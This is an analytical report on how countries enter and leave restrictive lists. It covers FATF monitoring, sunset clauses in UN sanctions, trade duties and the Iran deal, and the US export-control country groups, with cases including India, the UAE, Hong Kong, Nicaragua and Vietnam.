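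The harm to charities and poor customers comes from how banks respond. Suppose a bank earns $500 a year from a small charity's account and that extra checks on payments to a listed country would take staff time worth $800. The bank saves money by closing the account, even if the charity has done nothing wrong. The FATF tells countries not to cut off whole classes of customers and to protect aid and remittances, the money that migrants send home. In 2024 it consulted on changes to widen access to banking and began a project to stop countries from misusing its standards, according to A&O Shearman's *Outcomes from Financial Action Taskforce Plenary* (2024). None of this changes what the bank earns from the account or spends on checks. Britain has reduced the checks it requires. Its rules used to require extra checks for countries on both lists, as AAT Comment's *Updated list of high-risk and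 other monitored jurisdictions as of February 2026* (2026) explains. Since 30 June 2026, the checks have been automatically required only for countries on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), though firms must still apply them wherever they find a high risk.

Pakistan is the usual example of political influence. In 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list, and Pakistan's government cited the remark as proof of bias. Pakistan did have serious problems with terrorist financing, so political motives for a nomination do not make the findings wrong. But a country with powerful rivals is more likely to be nominated than a country with equally weak controls and no such rivals. Russia's case raises the suspicion that politics can also keep a country off the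 lists. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine and has not lifted the suspension, but it has put Russia on neither list despite Ukraine's appeals. The FATF has responded to concerns about political influence with greater openness, and its president told ACAMS in *FATF's new president discusses priorities, next round of evaluations* that it had published the review group's procedures for the first time. Clear procedures make an unjustified listing harder to defend, although they cannot stop members from choosing whom to nominate.

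A country that leaves the grey list may still face restrictions elsewhere, because the FATF does not control most of the benefits that the country hopes to gain by leaving. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows the FATF's, but removing a country from it requires a separate decision. When the European Commission tried to remove the United Arab Emirates in 2024, the European Parliament objected, and the removal took effect only in August 2025, almost 18 months after the FATF's decision. South Africa waited about three months. National Law Review advises American banks to reassess the risk when a country leaves the grey list rather than automatically relax their controls.

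### The earlier list, 2000 to 2006

The FATF's first attempt at ranking countries was harsher and more one-sided. In 2000 it published 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories", such as strict bank secrecy or a refusal to share information with foreign investigators. It reviewed 47 jurisdictions and listed 23, 15 in June 2000 and eight in 2001. Those listed included the Bahamas, Israel, Nigeria, Russia and several small Pacific islands, but no FATF member.

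| | 2000–2006 list | Present grey list |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the FATF reviews | Non-members | Members and non-members |
| Basis for listing | 25 separate criteria | Mutual evaluation, nomination or refusal to take part |
| Before listing | A review by FATF members | Usually a year to improve, then an agreed plan |
| Label | "Non-cooperative" | "Under increased monitoring" |

The earlier list prompted rapid changes in national law. Ukraine, for example, amended its legislation within weeks of the FATF's call for countermeasures in December 2002, and the FATF then withdrew the call. Russia moved from the bottom tier to the top, leaving the list in 2002 and becoming an FATF member in 2003.

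Small states and the IMF objected that the FATF judged non-members by criteria it did not apply in the same way to its own members. In 2002 the FATF agreed to pause new listings while the IMF and the World Bank tested assessments that would cover all countries. It added no more countries to that list, and the last one on it, Myanmar, left in October 2006. The present process began in 2007. Its agreed plans and common evaluations partly address the objection and make it harder for a government to claim that it did not know what the FATF wanted. Listed countries that are not FATF members still have no vote on their placement.

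## Do sunset clauses end restrictive measures?

A country stays on the FATF's grey list until the plenary decides to remove it. Under a sunset clause, a restriction ends on a set date unless decision-makers renew it. Some restrictions have ended on schedule, including the quotas that rich countries applied to textiles for decades. Others have continued past several end dates, often because the government that wanted to keep the restriction could renew it alone.

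### How the default changes the result

Suppose nine governments vote on a proposal that needs all their votes. Each favours it with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it passes is:

0.9^9 = 0.387, or about 39 per cent

A restriction has a 39 per cent chance of surviving if the proposal is to renew it, and a 61 per cent chance if the proposal is to lift it. In both cases the proposal usually fails, even though nearly every government supports it.

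The table gives the chance that a restriction survives one vote under different rules:

| Rule | Each government is 90% likely to want the restriction | Each government is 90% likely to want it lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ends unless all nine renew it | 39% | About one in a billion |
| Continues unless all nine lift it | Almost 100% | 61% |
| A majority of the nine decides | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Whether a restriction lapses or continues by default matters a great deal when one government can block a decision, and more so when the vote recurs. It makes no difference when a simple majority decides and everyone votes. If all nine governments had to agree to renew a restriction every year, it would survive three votes only about 6 per cent of the time, even if nearly all of them supported it. If all nine had to agree to lift it, it would survive three votes about 23 per cent of the time, even if nearly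 all of them opposed it.

Real governments bargain with one another and seldom change their minds at random, so these figures are not forecasts.

### UN sanctions with and without an end date

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. To impose or lift sanctions, it needs nine votes in favour and no veto from its five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. An abstention does not count as a veto.

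When sanctions have no end date, any permanent member of the Security Council can keep them in place by vetoing a resolution to lift them. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, calls this the "reverse veto", a term from the legal scholar David Caron. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, after it invaded Kuwait, and the United States used its reverse veto to prevent the Council from easing them. The general trade embargo ended only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion overthrew the Iraqi government.

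By then the Council had begun to set time limits more often. For example, it limited some of its 2001 sanctions on Liberia to one year. In *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, Oette (2002) wrote of the end of unlimited sanctions in the Council's recent practice.

Two Russian vetoes show how a time limit affects sanctions. In August 2023 the Security Council voted on whether to extend a travel ban and asset freeze against people obstructing a peace agreement in Mali. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations' *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council’s Failure to Renew Travel Ban*. The sanctions lapsed. In March 2024 the Council split the same way on whether to extend the mandate of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend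 Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The panel closed, but the sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date.

Russia had first proposed requiring the Council to renew the North Korean sanctions every year. According to *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024), this would have let Russia end them with a single veto, and the United States would not accept it. China also told the Council that sanctions should not be indefinite. Both governments had a principled argument for time limits, but Russia also had a practical interest, because it was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine and the panel had begun to report on the trade.

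Mali's government had asked the Council to end the sanctions, but the Council's three African members voted to keep them. The sanctions ended because Mali had a powerful ally, regardless of the state of the peace agreement. An end date can therefore lift restrictions on a state that has met none of its conditions, while a state without such an ally may still face renewal after meeting them all.

North Korea's case also shows the risk of giving monitors an end date when the restrictions they monitor have none. The sanctions committee can still collect evidence, but it works by consensus, so Russia or China can block even a request for information. Eleven governments set up their own monitoring team outside the UN in October 2024. Green and colleagues had expected Russia and China to dismiss any such body as untrustworthy.

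### Five-year reviews of anti-dumping duties

Trade law offers many more cases. A government may impose an anti-dumping duty when foreign companies sell goods below their normal value and this injures its own producers. Under Article 11.3 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, which took effect in 1995, the duty must end within five years unless the government does the following:

1. It starts a sunset review before the five years are over, either on its own initiative or because its producers have asked for one with supporting evidence.
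2. It finds that dumping would be likely to continue or recur without the duty.
3. It finds the same for injury to its producers.

*United States*, Howse and Staiger's commentary on a dispute over Japanese steel, explains that the US Department of Commerce decides the question about dumping and the International Trade Commission decides the one about injury. The duty ends if either answer is no.

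The five-year rule seems to have led governments to revoke more duties. *Anti-Dumping Sunset Reviews*, by de Melo, Cadot and Tumurchudur, counts the duties revoked each year from 1979 to 2005. When duties reached their fifth year, governments revoked at most 2% of them before the agreement and about 45% afterwards. Duties covered by the agreement also lasted less time on average, though the study's subtitle calls the reach of the WTO's rules "uneven".

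More than half the duties in this estimate outlasted their first end date. If the same share ended at every later review, about 30% would survive two reviews and 17% would survive three. The true numbers are probably higher, because the duties that survive the first review tend to be those that producers value most.

Producers decide many of these cases by whether they take part. Commerce opens a review of every duty, but must revoke the duty if no American producer responds. The EU announces that a duty is about to expire and lets it lapse if no producer asks for a review in time. An industry that has closed its factories or moved into other products may not take part. When American producers take part, Commerce rarely finds against them, so the US International Trade Commission's finding on injury usually decides the outcome.

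Commerce interprets the evidence in a way that makes it hard for exporters to win. Under a policy it published in 1998, it normally expects dumping to continue or resume if the duty is lifted when exporters kept dumping or stopped exporting while it was in force. To avoid that finding, an exporter has to sell at fair prices, in roughly the same quantities as before, while its customers pay the duty or live with the risk of one. Commerce's inference has some basis, since a company that cannot sell at a fair price may well dump again.

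Keeping a duty is also legally easier than introducing one. A government that first imposes a duty must show that dumping causes injury. In *United States* (2005), Mexico argued that a government renewing a duty must likewise show that the likely dumping would cause the likely injury, but the WTO's appeal judges found no such requirement in Article 11.3.

Anti-dumping duties can also run for more than five years between renewals. *How Long are Five Years?* examined all 21 jurisdictions that have imposed more than fifty anti-dumping duties, and found that most start the next five-year period when the review ends. Suppose a government imposes a duty in January 2010 and takes a year over each review. It renews the duty in January 2016 and January 2022, so the duty next comes up for expiry in January 2027, after 17 years and only two renewals. If each five-year period had started when the previous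 one expired, that date would have been January 2025.

### Emergencies that one person can renew

American national emergencies expire after a year unless the president extends them by publishing a notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. The president needs no one's approval and does not have to show an outside reviewer that the emergency still exists. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Tehran. It was still in force 45 years later, though the hostages had long since been released.

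The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally contained a stronger check, which let the two houses of Congress end an emergency without the president's approval. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use such "legislative vetoes", as Galbraith notes. Congress then changed the law so that a resolution to end an emergency goes to the president, who can veto it. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House of Representatives fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Congress succeeded in ending the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but Joe Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

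Presidents have used the same powers to continue export controls after the law authorizing them lapsed. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the main law on exports with both civilian and military uses, had an end date, and Congress repeatedly let it lapse while debating a replacement. When it expired in August 2001, George W. Bush declared an emergency over foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology. He kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president control foreign transactions during an emergency.

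The arrangement lasted 17 years. Exporters kept applying for the same licences, although the emergency law at first carried lower maximum fines for serious violations. In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which has no end date. The old statute's expiry brought foreign buyers no relief, because the executive had a second legal basis for the same controls.

### The EU's sanctions on Russia

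The EU's economic sanctions on Russia, which date from 2014, expire every six months unless all member governments agree to renew them. By the end of 2025, the governments had renewed them more than twenty times and had never let them lapse.

The independent-voter model fits this record poorly. If each of 27 governments were independently 99 per cent likely to agree each time, the sanctions would have had about one chance in 400 of surviving 22 votes. The votes were linked because a government that blocked renewal would have faced the anger of all the others, which also vote on its EU funds and on many other things it wants. Even governments that disliked the sanctions therefore let them continue.

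Member states could still demand concessions in return for their votes to renew EU sanctions on Russia. Hungary delayed the renewal due in January 2025 until it received assurances about energy supplies, and in March it secured the removal of several people from a separate list of sanctioned individuals. These concessions went to a member state rather than to Russia. A sunset clause with a unanimity rule may therefore strengthen the most reluctant member without helping the restricted state much.

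In December 2025 the other governments removed part of the risk by adopting a separate ban on returning the Russian central bank's assets to Russia, with no six-monthly vote. The EU had frozen about €210 billion of these assets under the six-monthly sanctions and was considering using the money to support a loan to Ukraine, but one veto could have released the assets. The governments adopted the ban under a treaty article on economic emergencies that requires only a qualified majority. They bypassed the sunset clause only when they thought it might end the freeze.

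### The end of textile quotas

From 1974 the Multi-Fibre Arrangement let rich countries limit how much clothing and cloth they imported from each developing country. In the trade talks that created the WTO, the importing countries agreed to phase the quotas out over ten years. They had to bring a growing share of their textile imports under normal trade rules, measured by their 1990 volume:

| Date | Additional share freed from quotas |
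|---|---|
| January 1995 | 16% |
| January 1998 | 17% |
| January 2002 | 18% |
| January 2005 | The remaining 49% |

Importing governments could choose which products to free first. They began with goods that few developing countries exported, or that had never been under quota, and left most of the sensitive clothing until the last day. This made the final step very large, and in 2004 textile associations from dozens of countries, including developing countries that feared Chinese competition, campaigned to postpone it.

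The quotas nevertheless ended on 1 January 2005. The agreement ruled out any extension, so those who wanted to keep the quotas would have needed the consent of the exporting countries that gained most from their expiry. China and India had no reason to consent, and large American and European retailers also wanted cheaper supplies.

Chinese exports of some garments then rose so fast that the United States and the EU imposed new limits. They relied on a special safeguard that China had accepted when it joined the WTO, and both later negotiated quotas with China. For a few weeks in the summer of 2005, millions of Chinese pullovers, trousers and bras sat in European ports because importers had used up the year's quota. The European limits ended after 2007 and the American ones after 2008, when the safeguard expired. China thus waited three or four years longer than the other exporters to be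 free of quotas.

### China's non-market treatment after 2016

China also accepted a special rule on anti-dumping when it joined the WTO in December 2001. An importing government normally decides whether a company is dumping by comparing its export price with its home price. Under section 15 of China's accession terms, governments could ignore Chinese prices and costs unless the Chinese company showed that it operated under market conditions. They often used prices from another country instead.

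Suppose a Chinese factory sells bicycles for $80 both at home and abroad. Under the normal method, it is not dumping. If the importing government instead uses a price of $120 from another country, it finds dumping of $40, or 50 per cent of the export price, and can set a duty to match.

The clause that put the burden of proof on the Chinese company expired "15 years after the date of accession", on 11 December 2016. China said that other members now had to use Chinese prices. The United States and the EU replied that only one subparagraph had ended and that the rest of section 15 still allowed them to use other prices, although the importing government might now have to show that market conditions were absent. The text gave some support to both readings, because negotiators had put an end date on one clause and left its introduction in place.

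China brought cases against the EU and the United States the day after the clause expired. It pursued the EU case until 2019, when it asked the panel to suspend its work, and the case lapsed a year later without a ruling. By then the practice had changed less than the law. The EU had replaced its list of non-market economies with a rule for any country with "significant distortions", which it has applied mostly to China. The United States had reviewed China's status in 2017 and again classified it as a non-market economy.

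The date therefore gave China some legal advantage but little relief from duties. Better drafting could have prevented the argument over the remaining words, but it would have been hard to stop importing governments from writing a new rule with a similar effect.

### The Iran deal's end dates

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, agreed in 2015 with six powers and the EU, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Much of the plan had end dates, some set in the plan itself and others in Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed it.

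| Provision | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UN controls on arms sales | October 2020 | Ended on time |
| UN controls on missile technology | October 2023 | Ended on time, though European governments kept their own |
| Resolution 2231 itself | October 2025 | Earlier sanctions returned in September 2025 |
| Limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium | January 2031 | Iran exceeded it from 2019, after the United States had left the deal |

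Until the first two dates, arms and missile sales to Iran needed the Council's approval. Brookings' *The New UNSCR on Iran* points out that the United States could always block that approval. After those dates, the United States would need a new resolution to keep the controls, which Russia or China could block.

In August 2020 the United States asked the Security Council to extend the arms embargo on Iran. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, China and Russia voted against, and the other 11 members abstained, according to Opinio Juris' *Pompeo’s Attempt to “Snapback” UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran* (2020). The draft received only two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without the vetoes.

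After the vote, Trump threatened to use the "snapback" instead, as CNAS (2020), an American security think tank, reported. This was the procedure in Resolution 2231 for bringing the old sanctions back:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance by another party.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
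3. If it does not, the earlier sanctions return automatically.

The negotiators had reversed the default, so that sanctions relief would end unless the Security Council voted to continue it. Russia could not preserve the relief with a veto, but the United States, Britain or France could veto its continuation. Galbraith argues that such "trigger terminations" make hesitant members more willing to pass a resolution, since they no longer risk being unable to end it. She thought the low threshold worthwhile for Iran but recommended higher ones elsewhere, because a single state could trigger termination if it merely believed that another had broken its promises.

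The American attempt failed because nearly all the other Council members held that the United States had given up its right to use the procedure when it left the deal in 2018. National Review (2020) had described a possible outcome in which Washington declared the sanctions restored and Russia, China and Iran ignored the declaration. America's European allies also treated the claim as void, and the embargo expired in October 2020.

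Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal. On 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure was due to expire, they notified the Council that Iran was in breach. They offered to delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, resumed talks with the United States and accounted for its enriched uranium. No agreement followed. A draft to continue sanctions relief won only four votes, as did a Russian and Chinese draft to extend Resolution 2231 by six months. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Salari (2025) reported in an Iranian newspaper article, *Will China and Russia's silent veto paralyze UN sanctions?*, that Tehran still rejected the move and Russia and China also refused to recognise it.

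The approaching end date probably hastened the return of the sanctions. The Europeans could wait and bargain while they could still act the following year, but near the end date, further delay meant losing their power to restore the sanctions. Iran had been under the resolution for just over ten years, and only three weeks remained. It now faces older sanctions that have no end date, and any permanent member can use the reverse veto to keep them in place.

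### What makes an end date hold

Most of these restrictions would have ended if nobody had acted, yet their histories differ widely. The default matters most when the people who want a restriction cannot renew it alone. Textile importers needed the exporters' consent, and the Council needed Russia's vote on Mali, but an American president can continue an emergency without anyone's consent. The government applying a restriction may also have another legal way to achieve the same result, as with export controls and Chinese prices. The dispute over what would have happened if the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year decision had lacked a majority shows that parties also need to agree on the default in advance.

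The burden of proof seems to affect how often renewal succeeds. Anti-dumping duties end far more often than national emergencies, probably in part because a government must make findings that exporters can challenge to renew the duties. But the burden matters much less if the reviewing authority treats almost any evidence as a reason to renew.

An independent reviewer can help sunset clauses end restrictive measures. The US International Trade Commission has six seats, no more than three of which can be held by one political party, and it has ended duties after the Commerce Department found that dumping was likely to resume. Its voting rule still favours domestic producers, since a tie keeps the duty in place. Independence also matters less when only one side presents a case, so reviews depend on whether exporters and the companies that buy from them can afford to take part.

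Organised beneficiaries may matter as much as any rule in determining whether a measure ends. American steelmakers know when a duty is due to expire and hire lawyers to defend it, while thousands of customers bear the cost of higher steel prices. Clothing retailers, by contrast, were large enough to argue for the end of quotas. The EU's sanctions show that strong political support can keep a measure in place even under a rule that ought to make renewal very difficult.

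These cases are too few and too different to show the effect of each feature separately, and the features often occur together. Governments that seriously intend to end a restriction may also write stricter clauses, in which case the clause is only part of the reason the restriction ends.

The record supports Koremenos's argument that end dates help to win consent. Textile exporters accepted another ten years of quotas, China accepted 15 years of unfavourable treatment, and Iran accepted limits that it would almost certainly have refused to make permanent. Only the textile exporters got roughly what they had expected, so China and Iran have good reason to ask for more than an end date before accepting another temporary restriction.

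## Moving between United States export-control country groups

American export controls have had no end date since 2018, so a country that wants better treatment needs the US government to move it to a more favorable country group. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains these groups in the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, as well as some military items.

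| Group | Countries in it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Members of four export-control regimes (A:1 to A:4), and countries eligible for a broad (A:5) or narrower (A:6) exception for strategic goods | The most licence exceptions |
| B | Countries that raise few general concerns | Several ordinary exceptions |
| D | Countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3) or missile technology (D:4), or that are under a US arms embargo (D:5) | Fewer exceptions and more restrictions on use |
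| E | Countries that the United States accuses of supporting terrorism or places under its own embargo | Very few exceptions |

A country can be in several groups at once. Until July 2026 the United Arab Emirates was in Group B, which gave exporters several license exceptions, but also in D:3 and D:4, which took some of them away. China is in D:1, D:3, D:4 and D:5.

### What a move changes

An exporter first looks up why the United States controls its product, then checks a chart to see whether products controlled for that reason need a licence for the destination. If so, the exporter looks for a licence exception, a standing permission that replaces an individual licence. The destination's country groups help determine which exceptions the exporter can use.

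The regulations give the example of a $10,000 item controlled for national security reasons. The destination was India until 2018, when BIS stopped requiring a licence to export such items there and so changed the destination to Chad. An exporter to Chad still needs a licence unless an exception applies. The item is too valuable for the small-shipment exception, but the exception for Group B countries might cover it.

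The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which moved the Emirates in 2026, gives another example. An American company wants to display a drone, controlled as missile technology, at a defence trade show in the Emirates. While the country was in D:4, the company needed an individual licence because it could not use the exception for temporary exports. Now it can use that exception if it meets the conditions. A sale would be treated differently, because the drone is still a controlled item and the broad exception that comes with A:5 does not list missile technology among the reasons for control it covers.

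### The Cold War precedent

In 1950 the United States and its allies began to coordinate their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Neutral countries stayed outside, and their companies could resell Western technology to the East or supply their own. The United States therefore used section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act to offer neutral countries the same licensing treatment as CoCom members if they agreed to comparable controls.

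The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes a more ambitious provision in the same law. The provision directed the president to certify CoCom members and cooperating countries whose export controls met the law's standards. The United States could then no longer control exports to those countries, with limited exceptions. By 1991 no president had certified any country, perhaps because doing so would have removed most of the government's power over exports there.

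The National Academies list negotiated arrangements with Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, among others, that provided for varying degrees of cooperation. These countries had bargaining power because CoCom's controls would have leaked without their help. CoCom dissolved on 31 March 1994, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (1994), the predecessor of BIS.

### India joins A:5

On 3 August 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved India from Country Group A:6 to A:5. The Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception lets exporters ship some sensitive goods to countries in either group without an individual license. It covers a limited range of goods for A:6 countries and a wider range for A:5 countries, including goods that the United States controls for several reasons at once.

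India had spent the previous two years joining export-control regimes, informal groups of governments that agree on what to control. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in December 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in January 2018. It had not joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although that group had exempted India from its main trade restriction in 2008.

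The Federal Register (2018) gives two main reasons for India's promotion: its membership of three of the four regimes, and its status as a Major Defense Partner, which the United States recognised in 2016. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, added a commercial reason, saying that American companies would be able to export a much wider range of products to Indian high-technology and military customers more efficiently, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Elevates India to Strategic Trade Authorization Tier 1 Status* (2018).

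Existing members of a regime decide by consensus whom to admit, so a government cannot be sure of joining by meeting a set standard. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where it objected to admitting India, but to none of the other three regimes. India's admission record may therefore reflect which countries had a vote as much as the quality of its export controls.

Membership in three regimes was not enough by itself to move a country out of A:6. Like India, South Africa belonged to three of the four regimes in 2018 and was in A:6, but BIS left it there. The most likely explanation is that India had greater strategic value to Washington.

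### The Emirates join A:5

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the United Arab Emirates from country groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5. The Emirates belongs to none of the four multilateral export-control regimes, so its row in the Group A table has a mark only under A:5. Mondaq describes its earlier status as a "mixed signal", because the rules had formally treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk.

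The UAE's promotion to A:5 is narrower than India's. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that A:5 status makes the country eligible for the STA exception, but the exception applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities.

BIS also kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips, which the country's move would otherwise have ended. At the time, BIS enforced that requirement only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. It therefore wrote a separate clause for the Emirates, with exemptions for these recipients:

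- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces, can receive chips without a licence and use STA. State-owned companies and government contractors cannot rely on this approval.
- **Eight American companies** and their subsidiaries have the same rights. They are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.
- **G42 and Core42**, two Emirati AI companies, can receive chips without a licence but cannot use STA.

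The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The rule's introduction says that they will have to apply to keep their approval if they have not become US companies by then, but it does not explain what would make them US companies.

Unlike the sunset clauses on sanctions and anti-dumping duties, this end date ends a permission, so the companies bear the risk of delay. The condition may serve a security purpose, since American authorities can supervise an American company more easily than a foreign one. But it requires a country that wants its own AI industry to let its leading companies change nationality.

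Other companies in the Emirates can ask for approval. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within another five. For STA, BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, the applicant's ability to comply with the rules, and its record of doing so. The rule has no provision for a missed deadline. Since only listed entities qualify, the applicant presumably has to keep waiting.

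BIS expects the whole change to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, although one application can cover a very large order.

### Which grounds another state could copy

The rule gives several grounds for promoting the Emirates. A government hoping to follow its example would find most of them difficult to reproduce.

| Stated ground | Could another state copy it? |
|---|---|
| Controls on sensitive trade, and work with American officials against diversion | Largely, with enough money and staff |
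| A technology cooperation deal, signed in May 2025 | Only if Washington wants one |
| Major Defense Partner status, granted in September 2024 | Only if Washington grants it |
| Help against Iran and its allies, and in the American military operation Epic Fury | Only with the right location and a shared enemy |
| More than $1 trillion of investment in the United States | Only for a few very rich states |
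| The largest US trading partner in the Middle East and a global logistics hub | Hardly |

Only the first ground describes how safely a country handles controlled goods. BIS calls the Emirates a regional leader in this respect and keeps an export control officer there, but it publishes no score or inspection record that another government could compare with its own. The Emirates had left the FATF grey list in 2024 by completing a published plan, but the rule does not mention this.

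The logistics hub could count both for and against promotion. A port that handles goods for much of the world is valuable to American exporters, but it is also a convenient place to divert shipments to Iran. BIS acknowledges this risk and promises to keep monitoring it. The list of approved recipients suggests that BIS trusted particular buyers more than the country as a whole.

India's promotion gave other governments a somewhat clearer example, because they could at least see that joining export-control regimes had helped. But membership is not sufficient for promotion, and it is not necessary either, since the United Arab Emirates later reached the same group without joining any regime. Governments therefore have little to guide them in deciding whether to put their effort into customs inspectors, arms purchases or investments in the United States.

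### Hong Kong and Nicaragua move down

On 21 May 2020 China announced plans for a national security law in Hong Kong. Six days later the US secretary of state certified to Congress that Hong Kong no longer deserved the separate treatment it had enjoyed under a 1992 US law. On 30 June, 40 days after China's announcement, BIS suspended all licence exceptions that gave Hong Kong better treatment than the mainland.

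The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) completed the demotion in December. It removed Hong Kong from Country Groups A:6 and B and placed it under China's four D groups. BIS argued that Hong Kong's loss of autonomy made it more likely that sensitive technology would pass to unauthorised users in mainland China. It acknowledged that Hong Kong still ran a separate export-control system, and did not criticise that system. Hong Kong was demoted because of Beijing's decision, so better work by its customs officers could not have restored its status.

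The Bureau of Industry and Security moved Nicaragua from Country Group B to D:1 and D:5 on 15 March 2024, the day the State Department placed it under an arms embargo. Its rule, *Revisions To Export, Reexport, and Transfer (In-Country) Controls for Nicaragua* (2024), cites the killing and kidnapping of protesters, the dismantling of democratic institutions and growing military ties with Russia. It also mentions Nicaragua's vote in support of Russia at the UN General Assembly in October 2022, though that vote, unlike the military ties, has little to do with the risk of diversion.

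Exporters to Nicaragua completely lost three licence exceptions, including those for small shipments and for Group B countries. They can still apply for licences. For items controlled for national security reasons, BIS generally approves applications for civilian customers, but has a presumption of denial for exports that would make a material contribution to weapons systems.

In both cases, exporters had about a month to deliver goods already on their way. Neither rule set out steps for the demoted government to regain its place.

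### Vietnam asks to move up

Vietnam is in D:1 and D:3. In February 2026 its leader, To Lam, met Donald Trump at the White House. According to The Star's *Trump to remove Vietnam from restricted tech list, says Hanoi* (2026), Vietnam's government announced that Trump had promised to instruct the relevant agencies to remove the country from the strategic export control list soon. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026) reported only that he would direct the agencies to consider removal.

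Vietnam was still asking to be removed from both groups six months later. At the end of August, VietNamNet (2026) reported that a deputy prime minister, Nguyen Van Thang, had urged the United States to do this soon. In November Vietnam was still in D:1, so it remained subject to the licence requirement for advanced chips.

Vietnam cannot tell whether US agencies are assessing its export controls, have found a problem or are doing nothing. A candidate for OECD membership can at least count the committees that have approved it. Vietnam stays in its current country group by default, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no deadline for responding.

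The promise came in the same week as Vietnamese airlines' plans to buy 90 Boeing aircraft. Mint's *Donald Trump to allow Vietnam to access restricted technology* put the week's deals at more than $39 billion. Vietnam also wanted to reduce its large trade surplus with the United States, so the deals do not show that it was paying for promotion. But without published criteria, other governments may suspect that purchases influence promotion decisions.

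Vietnam has continued to petition Washington publicly and politely. The chance to move to a less restricted group is supposed to encourage this kind of protest within the rules. But Vietnam may equally have few other options, so its patience is weak evidence that it accepts its rank.

### No published test, timetable or appeal

BIS has published no general test for moving a country between groups, no timetable for reviewing placements and no procedure for governments to appeal. The reasons it gives in each rule explain that decision and do not bind it in later ones. The Cold War law listed factors for deciding which countries to control, but it also let the president consider any other factors he thought appropriate.

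D:5 comes closest to an automatic rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copies this group from the State Department's list of countries under an arms embargo, and if the two differ, the State Department's list prevails. When the State Department lifted its embargo on Cambodia in November 2025, the D:5 restrictions stopped applying at once, although BIS did not remove the mark from its table until February 2026. Cambodia remains in D:1. The BIS rule *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) repeats the State Department's reason, Cambodia's "diligent pursuit of peace and security", including renewed defence cooperation with the United States. The link makes the groups more consistent but leaves the decision to the State Department's judgement.

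American law protects this discretion. Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can issue such rules without publishing a proposal, inviting comments or delaying the effective date, and the ordinary provisions for challenging an agency's decision in court do not apply. In India's case, BIS said that waiting for public comment would undermine the rule's foreign policy objectives. American exporters and their competitors would have been the most likely to comment, but a comment period might also have led BIS to explain why India qualified and other countries did not.

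Companies have more protection than countries. A company on the Entity List, which names foreign buyers subject to special licence requirements, can ask to be removed. Companies in the Emirates now also have a 30-day procedure, so BIS is evidently able to set deadlines.

A country's treatment can also worsen while its group stays the same. Under the chip rule of November 2026, designers of advanced chips can qualify for "authorized" status only if they are headquartered in A:1, A:5 or Taiwan, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Israel is outside those groups, so the rule excludes its designers even though BIS had not demoted the country.

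### Discretion or rules

One argument for discretion is that it lets BIS act quickly. Under a three-year review cycle like the UN's, Hong Kong might have kept its privileges long after BIS had concluded that goods sent there could end up in mainland China. Much of the evidence of diversion also comes from intelligence that a government cannot publish. And if BIS published exact thresholds, a foreign government could meet them on paper while still allowing goods to be diverted.

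Discretion also gives the United States bargaining power. It can combine promotion with defence cooperation or investment, and tailor the result, as it did with the approved recipients in the Emirates. From Washington's point of view, an automatic test would remove this leverage. It might also oblige BIS to promote a country with a hostile government because its customs controls were excellent.

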